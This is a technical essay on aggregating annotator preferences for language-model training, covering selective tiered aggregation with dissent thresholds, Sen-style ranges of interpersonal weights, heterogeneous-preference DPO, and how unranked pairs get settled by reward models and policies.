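Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, withdraw comparisons. Their method sorts options into tiers. Every option in a higher tier ranks above every option in a lower one, and options in the same tier stay unranked against each other. The developer chooses a dissent threshold τ, which is at least 0 and less than one half. With p annotators, the method looks for the tiers that

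- maximise the number of pairs whose members are in different tiers,
- on the condition that, whenever x is in a higher tier than y, at most τp annotators fail to rank x strictly above y.

A tie counts as dissent, and so does a gap, because the method records missing preferences as ties. At τ = 0 every comparison must be unanimous. With τ just below one half, every comparison needs an absolute majority. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one best set of tiers for each threshold, and their algorithm finds it in four steps:

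1. For every ordered pair, count w(x, y), the number of annotators who rank x above y, tie them or leave a gap. These are the people the group would go against by putting y above x.
2. Draw an arrow from x to y if w(x, y) is greater than τp. The arrow means that y can't go above x.
3. Find the strongly connected components. These are the largest sets of options in which one can follow arrows from any option to any other. Each set becomes a tier, because in a loop of arrows every option must be at least as high as the next, which puts them all level.
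4. Put the tiers in order with a topological sort, which arranges them so that every arrow between tiers points downwards.

For the five annotators, the first step gives these counts:

| Placement | Annotators who prefer the opposite | Gaps | Total dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b above a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| b above c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c above b | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| c above a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
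| a above c | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a, b or c above d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d above a, b or c | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On a panel of five, a threshold below one half allows at most two dissenters. Even with two allowed, the algorithm draws arrows from a to b, from b to c and from c to a, because each opposite placement has four dissenters. These arrows form a loop, so a, b and c share a tier above d. Lower thresholds only add arrows, so the result is the same at every such threshold and matches the intersection rule.

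This outcome depends on counting gaps as dissent. If only opposite preferences counted, putting a above c would go against two annotators, which a threshold of 0.4 allows. The arrow from c to a would disappear, and the ranking would be a, b, c, d, even though more annotators prefer c to a than a to c. At a threshold of 0.3, the loop would return.

When annotators agree more, the ranking emerges gradually as the threshold allows more dissenters to be overruled. In an example from the paper, five annotators unanimously prefer A and B to C and D. Overruling one annotator on a pair separates A from B, and overruling two produces a complete ranking. The result can change only at thresholds that correspond to a whole number of dissenters, so a developer can compute every possible ranking and compare them.

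### What tiers give up

Suppose annotators 1 and 3 were the whole panel. Annotator 1 ranks a over b over c, and annotator 3 ranks c over a over b. Both put a over b, so the intersection rule does too, and it leaves c unranked against both a and b. A general quasi-ordering allows this, but tiers don't. The annotators disagree about a and c, so a and c must share a tier. They also disagree about b and c, so b must be in that tier too, and the unanimous preference for a over b is lost.

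This is also how the method avoids Weymark's theorem. Once τ allows at least one dissenter, nobody has a veto, but the method violates weak Pareto because it can leave a unanimous preference out of the group ranking. It violates independence too.

At τ = 0, the ranking shows only those unanimous comparisons that fit into tiers, although Kadekodi and colleagues describe it as showing every comparison on which all users agree. A developer who wants unanimity should therefore prefer the intersection rule, which keeps every unanimous comparison. One of the paper's datasets has 175 computer science departments, ranked separately in five research areas. At τ = 0, the method puts all of them in a single tier, so it shows no comparisons between them. Even five random rankings would agree on about one pair in sixteen, or some 950 pairs here.

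Tiers are easier to defend at higher thresholds. In the running example, a threshold of 0.4 allows a over b and b over c, but not a over c. A quasi-ordering that respects the threshold could keep either of the first two comparisons but not both, and choosing between them would be arbitrary because they have identical support. Tiers drop both, which loses information but gives a unique answer.

*Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011) describes an earlier method that adds comparisons instead. The method finds the lowest threshold that produces no cycles, then adds any comparisons that transitivity requires. For the five annotators, it would require three votes and then add a over c, which only annotator 1 believes.

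Cheng and Hüllermeier prefer to fit a probability model to the rankings first, and to rank a pair only if the model gives one order a high enough probability. They prove that this always gives a transitive ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. This is because if x's reward exceeds y's by more than some margin, and y's exceeds z's by more than that margin, then x's must also exceed z's by more than that margin.

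However, the fitted model has already removed some of the disagreement. Using the rewards fitted earlier to the five annotators with gaps dropped, a 58% threshold would rank only one pair among a, b and c. It would put a above c, although most annotators who ranked that pair preferred c.

### Missing answers and new options

The paper's guarantees are strongest for the top of the ranking. If an absolute majority prefers one response to each of its rivals, that response is alone in the top tier at every threshold above some level. The majority can be different people for each rival, so a compromise that few annotators rank first can still win. The level measures how contested the win is. If no response beats all its rivals, the top tier always has at least two members. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that people need to deliberate further.

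Because missing preferences count as dissent, any comparison that the method does make will hold once the answers come in, whatever they are.

Adding an option can merge tiers, but it can't split a tier or reverse a ranking. Borda count lacks this guarantee, and in the running example, adding a copy of c moved b ahead of a. But a merger can still erase a ranking that all users agree on. Kadekodi and colleagues give an example with two users who both prefer i to j. A third option, z, is then added. The first user thinks it is exactly as good as i, and the second thinks it is exactly as good as j. Both still prefer i to j, but each tie counts as dissent, so all three options merge into one tier at every threshold. Because a language model can always produce one more response, a developer could lose a unanimous ranking by sampling too many candidates.

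The threshold also limits how many people can be overruled on each comparison, but not how often any one person is overruled. With fifty annotators and τ = 0.1, the same five people could lose on every pair, or the losses could fall on many different people. Kadekodi and colleagues show that, with n options and p annotators, the ranking contradicts at most (n²/4) × τp people on at least one pair. With four responses, that is twenty of the fifty annotators. With ten responses, the formula gives 125, which is more than the whole panel, so the bound no longer limits how many people the ranking can contradict.

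### Results on five datasets

Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on sports journalists' votes for NBA coach of the year, six fans' rankings of seasons of the television show *Survivor*, five published rankings of US law schools, the computer science rankings, and a Japanese survey about sushi. The table compares unanimity with the highest threshold below one half. The last two columns give the share of all individual preferences that the group ranking contradicts.

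| Dataset | Options | Voters | Pairs unranked, τ = 0 | Pairs unranked, highest τ | Contradicted, highest τ | Contradicted, Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA coaches | 7 | 100 | 100% | 28.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| *Survivor* seasons | 39 | 6 | 94.9% | 42.5% | 0.2% | 6.8% |
| Law schools | 20 | 5 | 40.5% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Computer science departments | 175 | 5 | 100% | 95.5% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
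| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

At the highest threshold, the method found a single winner in four datasets. The exception was law schools, where Stanford and Yale shared the top tier. Only the sushi data gave a complete ranking, which required a threshold of 0.48, so the ranking contradicts nearly half of the respondents on some pairs. Borda count contradicts just as many preferences on these data, but its output doesn't show how much people disagree.

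Selective aggregation improves on Borda count partly because it leaves some pairs unranked, and an unranked pair can't contradict anyone. On the NBA data, it contradicts about 9% of preferences per ranked pair, which is no better than Borda count's 8.3%. On the *Survivor* and law school data, it still beats Borda count by this measure.

The paper also presents the method as robust. Selective rankings never reversed a pair when the researchers randomly dropped or flipped 10% of individual preferences, while Borda count reversed 4.8% of pairs on the NBA data after dropping and up to 19% after flipping. But the appendix shows that at the highest threshold, dropping 10% of preferences erased every comparison in four of the five datasets, all but the NBA one. This left all the items in a single tier, with no pairs to reverse. Missing preferences count as dissent, so comparisons close to the limit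 fail as soon as a few answers disappear. The same test left Borda count's sushi ranking unchanged.

### Training a toxicity detector

The paper's experiment most relevant to AI training uses DICES, a dataset in which 123 people labelled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. The researchers chose five annotators at random and combined their labels by majority vote, by a version of Borda count and by selective aggregation. They used an in-house expert's ratings as a fourth set of labels. They trained a small language model, BERT-Mini, on each set and compared its predictions with the labels of the other 118 annotators.

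Each person's error was the average of the share of benign conversations marked toxic and the share of toxic ones marked benign, so random guessing would give 50%. The labels from selective aggregation had an average error of 28.2%, against 37.8% for majority vote. The model trained on the selective aggregation labels had an error of 29.9% for the five training annotators and 39.9% for the 118 held-out ones, compared with 38.4% and 44.5% for the model trained on Borda labels. About 60% of the held-out annotators had an error of 40% or less with selective aggregation, compared with about 20% with either majority vote or Borda count. The expert's labels also had a high error, so many annotators disagreed with the expert.

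These differences are substantial, but they come from one random panel of five people, and another panel might have given a different result. An error of 39.9% is still closer to guessing than to agreement.

The experiment also didn't use the standard method. DICES annotators labelled conversations one at a time, so two conversations that an annotator called toxic look tied, even if the annotator thought one was much worse. Kadekodi and colleagues therefore ignored ties, weighting each comparison by the views of only the annotators who labelled the two conversations differently. They acknowledge that τ loses its usual meaning as a result. The experiment suggests that ordering conversations by toxicity can produce better training labels than a yes-or-no vote, but it doesn't test the guarantee that each comparison overrules only a fixed share of people.

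### Sparse data and small panels

Kadekodi and colleagues warn that the output may collapse into a single tier when many preferences are missing, and that this makes the method impractical for large applications that collect only a few preferences from each user. Most preference training works this way. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 3,603 annotators, who completed a median of 26 conversations each. Almost every annotator's view is missing on almost every pair, so if the method counted the whole pool, it would rank nothing.

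A developer could instead apply the threshold rule separately to each prompt, counting only the people who saw that prompt. But these panels are usually too small to offer many distinct thresholds. With two annotators, as for the experts in MultiPref, any rule that tolerates dissent from less than half the panel requires unanimity. With three, allowing one dissenter is the same as majority rule. With five, the only option between majority and unanimity is to allow one dissenter.

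*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that five annotators comparing the aesthetic quality of images were unanimous on only 42.4% of pairs. Requiring unanimity would leave more than half of the pairs unranked, even before any tiers merged.

Thresholds often leave several responses at the top, too. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and a response counted as acceptable if at least two of them accepted it. More than one response passed on 79.4% of prompts. Response A ranked first overall when only each prompt's single winner counted, but Response B ranked first when every acceptable response counted.

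### Who should set the threshold?

Kadekodi and colleagues suggest that a developer could look at the rankings for all thresholds before choosing one. A funder with money for three proposals, for example, could take the lowest threshold that leaves exactly three in the top tier. A developer could also tune τ like any other training setting to reduce overfitting. Both approaches are practical, but they let whoever sets the threshold see which options each threshold favours. In the running example, if gaps don't count as dissent, a developer who wants a to win only has to move the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4.

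The quality of the data seems a more neutral basis for choosing τ. Kadekodi and colleagues propose taking the rate of missing or noisy preferences into account, and write that a comparison would still hold if a share τ of preferences changed. This can't be true when τ is high. With five annotators and τ = 0.4, a comparison may have three votes for it and two against, and one changed vote reverses the majority. A lower τ protects better against noise because it requires a wider margin. Errors may also be concentrated on a few difficult pairs, so the error rate for a particular pair may be well above an average of 5%.

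Another approach is to choose the rule that gives the most stable results. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both groups, and choosing the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. A developer could compare thresholds this way, but would have to penalise unranked pairs. Otherwise a threshold strict enough to put everything in one tier would score best, because its two results would always be identical.

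Voting theorists have traditionally justified high thresholds as protection for the status quo. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) uses supermajority requirements to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and to keep it out of cycles. It deliberately applies the requirement only to alternatives that would replace the status quo, which can stay without a supermajority.

For a language model, the closest thing to a status quo is its behaviour before preference training, which nobody voted for. Protecting that behaviour is hard to justify on questions of style, but easier where a mistaken change could do serious harm. A developer might reasonably require 90% support before a model stops refusing a type of dangerous request, but only a majority before it writes shorter answers. The Schulze paper allows different requirements for alternatives in the same referendum. Deciding which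 questions need the higher threshold means judging which mistakes would be worse. Annotators' rankings of responses don't contain that judgment, so the developer has to get it from somewhere else, preferably before seeing the votes.

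## Can rough comparisons of how much people care fill the gaps?

Majority rule, the intersection rule and the thresholds between them all count the people on each side of a pair, so an annotator who mildly prefers shorter answers counts as much as one whom a wrong answer could seriously harm. If a developer could compare such stakes even roughly, a group could rank some of the pairs its members disagree on without giving anyone a veto.

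Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Many everyday judgments need something in between. As Pivato recounts in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010), Sen asked whether the emperor Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can answer no without knowing exactly how much of Nero's pleasure would offset another Roman's suffering.

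### Weights within a range

Sen's method starts with a number uᵢ(x) for person i's welfare under option x. Each person's numbers are on a private scale, so one unit may mean more for one person than for another. A weight wᵢ converts person i's units into common ones. The developer doesn't know the weights exactly, only that they belong to some set W. Option x ranks at least as high as y when

sum over i of wᵢ × (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0, for every list of weights in W

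Each list of weights gives a complete utilitarian ranking, which orders options by total welfare. Sen's ranking keeps only the comparisons that hold in all of these rankings. It works like the intersection rule, with lists of weights in place of people, so it is a quasi-ordering for the same reason.

If the developer knows nothing about the weights, W includes, for each person, a list that gives weight only to that person. Then x ranks at least as high as y only if nobody is worse off under x, which is the Pareto ranking that the intersection rule produces. If the developer knows the weights exactly, W contains a single list and the ranking is complete.

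Suppose a chatbot serves experts and beginners, and r is the experts' weight divided by the beginners' weight. The developer is confident only that r lies between 1/2 and 2. Changing from y to x raises experts' welfare by 6 units and lowers beginners' by 2, so it increases total welfare if 6r is more than 2.

| Effect of changing from y to x | Total welfare rises if | Group ranking |
|---|---|---|
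| Experts gain 6, beginners lose 2 | r is above 1/3 | x over y |
| Experts gain 3, beginners lose 2 | r is above 2/3 | unranked |
| Experts gain 1, beginners lose 3 | r is above 3 | y over x |

With this range, x wins if the experts' gain is more than twice the beginners' loss, and y wins if it is less than half that loss. Sen also described a family of such rankings, from no comparability at 0 to full comparability at 1. In the two-group case, r could range from α to 1/α. The example has α = 1/2, and its unranked pair would be ranked if α exceeded 2/3.

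No one has a veto if W excludes extreme weights, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh any particular loss. Weymark's oligarchy theorem doesn't apply, since it assumes that strengths of preference can't be compared between people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why measuring each person's strengths separately doesn't help. A difference on a private scale has meaning only relative to another difference on that scale. That second difference involves a third option, which independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out using. If differences are comparable between people, Arrow's other conditions allow weighted sums of welfare, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

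### The cycle with strengths added

Annotators 1, 2 and 3 produce the majority cycle in the running example. Suppose we also knew how good each response was for them, on private scales where d scores 0:

| Annotator | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Let W contain every list of weights in which no weight is more than twice another. Moving from a to b, annotator 2 gains 8 units and annotators 1 and 3 lose one unit each. Even if their units count double, their combined loss is only 4, so b ranks above a. Similar arithmetic puts c above a. But b and c remain unranked because annotators 1 and 2 each gain one unit from b while annotator 3 loses two, so which option comes out ahead depends on the weights.

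The cycle is gone, and a now ranks below both alternatives, even though two of these three annotators prefer a to b. Other invented numbers would give a different result, because the rankings don't determine how strong the preferences are.

Annotators 4 and 5 find some responses incomparable, so giving each response a single welfare number would misrepresent their views. A developer could instead give each response a range of numbers for these annotators, and accept a comparison only if it holds for every choice of numbers within the ranges. A gap in an annotator's ordering would then block a comparison only if that annotator might have enough at stake to change the result, whereas under the intersection rule any gap blocks it.

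### How much can a rough comparison settle?

If x has the higher total under each of two lists of weights, it also has the higher total under any average of them. A developer can therefore treat W as convex, meaning that it contains all such averages, and check only its corners, which are r = 1/2 and r = 2 for the experts and beginners.

Pivato (2009) argues in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the choice to a relatively small part of the Pareto frontier, the set of options where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The frontier's slope at each point shows how many units beginners lose when experts gain one more. With two groups and a convex set of possible outcomes, a point remains an option only if that number lies within the range for r.

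How much a rough comparison eliminates depends on the frontier's shape. If the frontier is a quarter circle, so that each further gain for one group means a larger loss for the other, a range from 1/2 to 2 eliminates 59% of the curve and a range from 0.8 to 1.25 eliminates 86%. If the frontier is a straight line on which the other group loses one unit for every unit gained, neither range eliminates anything. Rough comparisons are therefore most useful when one side has much more at stake, as when a small convenience for some users exposes others to serious harm. They are unlikely to settle an ordinary dispute about formatting.

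Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, show how comparisons between pairs of people can combine into comparisons for a whole group. They assume that if two separate coalitions both prefer x to y, the combined coalition does too. The weights must then be consistent, like exchange rates. If one of annotator 1's units is worth two of annotator 2's, and one of annotator 2's is worth three of annotator 3's, then one of annotator 1's is worth six of annotator 3's. For five annotators, four exact comparisons that connect everyone are enough to determine all the weights.

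Errors in rough comparisons multiply when the comparisons are chained. If four comparisons link two people, and each is accurate to within a factor of two, the estimated ratio of their weights could be off by a factor of 16. Comparing everyone with the same person would limit the error between any two people to a factor of four.

Pivato distinguishes two reasons for having a range of conversion rates. We may not know the true rate, or there may be no exact rate. If a true rate exists, a developer could complete the ranking by averaging over the possible rates, but would also have to justify the choice of units, because it can change the result. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2, and a change gives experts one unit and takes one from beginners. The experts' gain is worth 1.25 on average in beginners' units, so the change looks good, but the beginners' loss is worth 1.25 on average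 in experts' units, which makes the same change look bad.

People can also disagree about how much priority the worse-off should get, and Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) allow for this by using a set of evaluation functions instead of weights.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

All of these methods need welfare numbers, and annotators usually provide only choices. The Bradley-Terry model appears to fill in the missing strengths by treating a more consistent choice as a larger difference in reward. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that consistency can be a poor guide to importance. People will almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so Bradley-Terry assigns about the same value to fixing each. Whitfill and Slocum prove that even for a single person's preferences, no algorithm using only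 such choices can always find the best available model, because the choices don't determine how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

Even if consistency did measure strength, pooling choices from different people would hide it. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide annotators into types, each with its own rewards, and aim to maximise the average reward across the population. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices. They prove that, under mild assumptions, weighted sums are the only way to combine the types' rewards without such constants affecting the ranking. They weight people equally but accept that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged groups.

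Anonymous data cannot reveal this average because different populations can produce nearly the same data. In the uniform population, everyone chooses x over y 60% of the time. In the split population, 80% of people choose x 75% of the time and the other 20% choose it one time in a thousand, which also averages to about 60%.

| | Uniform population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share choosing x | 60% | 60% |
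| Average reward difference | 0.41 in favour of x | 0.50 in favour of y |
| Chance that one person, asked twice, picks x both times | 36% | 45% |

If each person answers once and the dataset omits names, the two populations produce the same data, even though x has the higher average reward in one and y in the other. Collecting more answers of the same kind would therefore not show which option has the higher average reward.

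Shirali and colleagues prove a general version that covers any continuous relationship between rewards and choices. In one proof, they take a population, multiply everyone's rewards by γ, and add people who are indifferent to everything until the original members make up 1/γ of the total. Each response keeps the same average reward, but as γ grows, nearly all the answers come from indifferent people and the data approach coin flips. If everyone originally has a reward difference of 1 in favour of x, x wins 73% of comparisons at first, 55% at γ = 10, and 50.5% at γ = 100. Populations with opposite average rankings can all come arbitrarily close to coin flips in this way, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough to do better than guessing on every population.

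The average also depends on Shirali and colleagues' assumption that the same curve relates rewards to choices for every type. This puts all types on one scale, so in Sen's terms, W contains a single list of weights. As a result, a careful annotator with little at stake may count for more than a careless one with a lot at stake. In PluriHarms, for example, this could favour the stricter annotators, whom Ghafouri and colleagues found more consistent.

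A survey example in the paper shows a related difficulty. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from 5,101 people's answers about how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. Average reward favoured "not at all likely", while Borda count favoured a milder answer that was no group's first choice. These rewards come from how each group's answers were distributed, and a group's members can agree without caring very much.

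### What more labels from the same person can fix

In the table, people are more likely to pick x both times in the split population than in the uniform one, so a developer can detect the split by linking two answers from each person. The chance of picking x twice, minus the square of the overall share picking x, gives the variance in people's choice probabilities. This variance is 0 in the uniform population and 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 in the split one.

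Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimization. Their method requires knowing that two answers came from the same person, but not that person's name or type. In a simulation with three equally common types, the correction brought the trained policy closer to the one that maximises average reward.

However, the correction is an approximation, and it can fail when a few people care intensely. For the split population, the true average favours y, but the ordinary estimate favours x by 0.41 and the nearest corrected estimate favours x by even more, about 0.70. Choice probabilities near zero hardly change as a preference gets stronger, so two answers per person can show that a minority disagrees but not how strongly.

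A developer could collect more. Suppose every pair goes to a panel with one member of each type, and the types are equally common. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

P(all choose x) / P(all choose y) = e^(sum of the types' reward differences)

The choices of unanimous panels therefore show the average reward difference. The split population corresponds to five types, four of which choose x 75% of the time. Only about 0.4% of its panels are unanimous, but 92.5% of those choose y, which correctly implies an average difference of 0.50 in favour of y.

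This wastes almost all the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must waste data this way. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results would use the data better, but the developer would need to identify the types and train a model for each.

They also tested the unanimous-panel method on Anthropic's HH dataset, using simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained policies. But the simulated annotators answered each question repeatedly until they all agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

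Existing datasets seldom contain enough answers from each person even to estimate the spread well. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites one collection of 240,000 votes on language models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Measuring how strongly one person prefers a response takes many more. Someone who picks y ten times out of ten could easily have odds of 20 to 1 or 1,000 to 1 of picking it, and may just be remembering their previous answer. Asking each person to rank several responses is another way to link their judgments. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mixture of annotator types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

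### Asking people how much they care

When annotators rate intensity, researchers don't have to infer strength of preference from consistency. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labelers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between responses. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the amounts contained information that the choices lacked.

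Ratings like these could distinguish a spelling correction from a medical one, but they don't show whether a five-dollar improvement matters equally to two people. Pivato points out that using money to compare people favours the rich, who tend to value each dollar less. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes everyone appear to care equally overall. This is a reasonable way to calibrate labelers who work for one developer when the goal is to recover that developer's preferences, as it is for Whitfill and Slocum. For people with conflicting interests, it would assume that everyone has the same amount at stake overall.

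*Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) discusses similar problems with setting everyone's worst option to zero and best option to one. If the options are ice cream flavours, this method implies that the choice matters equally to everyone, though one person may care far more than another. The scale also depends on which options the developer includes. In the table of invented strengths, suppose a new response scores −10 for annotator 2 and 0 for the others. Annotator 2's range doubles, so this annotator's preferences among a, b and c count half as much.

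A developer could allow for these errors by using ratings to set a range of weights instead of exact ones. For example, the group ranking could include only comparisons that hold when any annotator's scale is doubled or halved. Some pairs would stay unranked, but the ratings would not need to be precise.

### People also disagree about the weights

Someone still has to decide which weights are plausible. Greaves and Lederman examine a theory that derives comparisons between people from "extended preferences", preferences about being different people in different situations. For example, Agnes might prefer being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. The economist John Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences. More recent writers accept that these preferences differ between people, so the theory needs a rule for combining them.

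Greaves and Lederman build on Weymark's theorem to prove that if the combining rule treats everyone equally and satisfies conditions like Weymark's, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, everyone has a veto over a wide range of comparisons. Their version requires only moderately diverse preferences. These vetoes bring back the problem that comparisons between people were meant to solve. The theorem concerns how well off people are, and Greaves and Lederman expect comparing the sizes of gains and losses to add further difficulties.

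Ranges of weights can have the same weakness. Suppose the group accepts a comparison only if it holds throughout every annotator's range for r. An annotator who thinks r could be as low as 1/4 would block the change that gives experts 6 and takes 2 from beginners. One who thought any ratio was possible would return the group to the Pareto ranking.

With two groups, there is a way around this, because an exact view about the weights is a single number, their ratio. If an odd number of annotators each name a ratio, majority voting on every trade-off gives the same result as using the median ratio, so it can't produce a cycle. But with three groups, if annotators 1, 2 and 3 each gave weight only to their own welfare, for example, their votes would recreate the cycle among a, b and c.

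Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence because they know of no good argument for it in this setting. They reject Borda count as a replacement because it relies on an option's position in each person's ranking, and anyone willing to rely on positions could use them to compare people directly, without extended preferences. They suggest looking instead for a version of Kemeny's rule that uses utilities. One unusual judgment would then count as a disagreement to minimise but wouldn't block a comparison. They don't supply such a rule, and they doubt for other reasons that extended preferences can explain comparisons between people.

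Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that relaxing independence already allows some comparisons between people. Under Borda count, for example, a response that moves up one place in one annotator's ranking and down one place in another's keeps the same score. Standard preference training behaves like Borda count, so it can give an annotator more influence over whether x or y scores higher when more of the sampled responses fall between them in that annotator's ranking. A developer who rejects Sen's weights as too speculative may therefore still be comparing how much people care, using a measure that depends on which responses the model generated.

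## How can a partial order train a model?

The intersection rule, dissent thresholds and Sen's ranges of weights can all produce a group ranking that leaves some pairs of responses unranked. Machine-learning papers usually call such a ranking a partial order. A reward model gives every response a number and the policy gives every response a probability, so neither can leave a pair unranked. Some later stage of training will therefore rank any pair that the developer's rule doesn't.

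### What settles an unranked pair

The five annotators agree only that a, b and c are better than d. Suppose the developer trains a reward model on these three comparisons and nothing else. The loss is

−log σ(r(a) − r(d)) − log σ(r(b) − r(d)) − log σ(r(c) − r(d))

No term in the loss compares a, b and c with one another. If the model could give each response any reward, with a small penalty on large rewards, these three would end up with equal rewards, because swapping any two of their rewards changes neither the loss nor the penalty, and the sum of the loss and the penalty has only one minimum.

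As described earlier, reinforcement learning then multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Since a, b and c have equal rewards, they get the same factor and keep their starting ratios:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after training | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | almost 0 |

The model still produces *a* five times as often as *c*, although two annotators prefer *c* to *a* and only one prefers *a* to *c*. That ratio comes from what the model learned before preference training.

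A real reward model can't set each reward separately. It computes rewards from features of the text, so training on the agreed pairs also affects how it ranks the others. Suppose the only feature is length, and a, b and c are longer than d by three, two and one paragraphs. The model learns that longer is better and ranks a over b over c. The reward gap between a and c is two thirds of the gap between a and d, even though the annotators agreed about a and d but not about a and c.

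A reward model's values also depend on the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words. They reproduced the differences by training their own reward models on both families, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. Two developers who use different language models could therefore settle the same unranked pair in opposite ways, even with identical annotations.

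A policy may not adopt the priorities its reward model has learned. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how annotators and models choose when written principles conflict or don't decide the case. Reward models fine-tuned on human preferences closely matched the priorities annotators gave to different principles, but RLHF didn't necessarily pass those priorities on to the language model.

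### Dropping disputed pairs

The simplest approach is to train only on clear comparisons. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared candidate answers to legal questions using a fixed hierarchy of criteria, discarded the ties, and kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Llama 3 also discarded pairs of similar responses before direct preference optimization (DPO).

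Chen and colleagues also tested how a model ranks the kind of pair that developers drop. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, the model predicted a chance near 0% or 100% that one translation in a new tied pair would beat the other. In DPO, the change in a response's probability implies a reward. With the weakest of three penalties for moving away from the starting model, the difference in reward between the two translations had a standard deviation of 13.2 on tied pairs, against 12.0 on clear ones.

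Dropping a pair therefore doesn't make the model neutral about it. Developers still have a practical reason to drop tied pairs, because adding them to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, made the translations worse. These ties came from an automatic score, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would rank pairs that people dispute.

### Keeping the vote shares

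Instead of dropping a disputed pair, a developer can label it with the share of annotators who chose each response. If a share p chose x over y, and Δ is x's reward minus y's, the loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, so the best reward difference for a single pair is log(p/(1 − p)). With gaps dropped, two of three annotators chose c over a, so the best difference is 0.69 in favour of c. A vote of 49 to 1 gives 3.9, and an even split gives 0. When every pair has the same number of votes, using this loss is the same as training on each vote separately, so the rewards again follow Borda count.

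Vote shares record the size of a majority, but they can't distinguish an evenly split panel from one whose members are all indifferent. In a study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tried predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested whether the models ranked the chosen response higher and whether the models could identify pairs that divided annotators. A developer could use such a model to find disputes, but would still have to turn each distribution into a single reward before ordinary reinforcement learning.

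### An experiment on keeping disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) compared several ways of handling disagreement. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for each of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

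The researchers made five versions of the toxicity data and used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change relative to the same models before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
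| The most common rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also removes disagreement, did almost as well. Unlike majority voting, an average can distinguish ratings of 3, 3 and 5 from three ratings of 3, so the benefit may come from keeping degrees of toxicity. That would help explain why the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.198 when they kept every rating but reduced the scale to yes or no. Graded labels also did better than a majority's yes or no in the DICES experiment.

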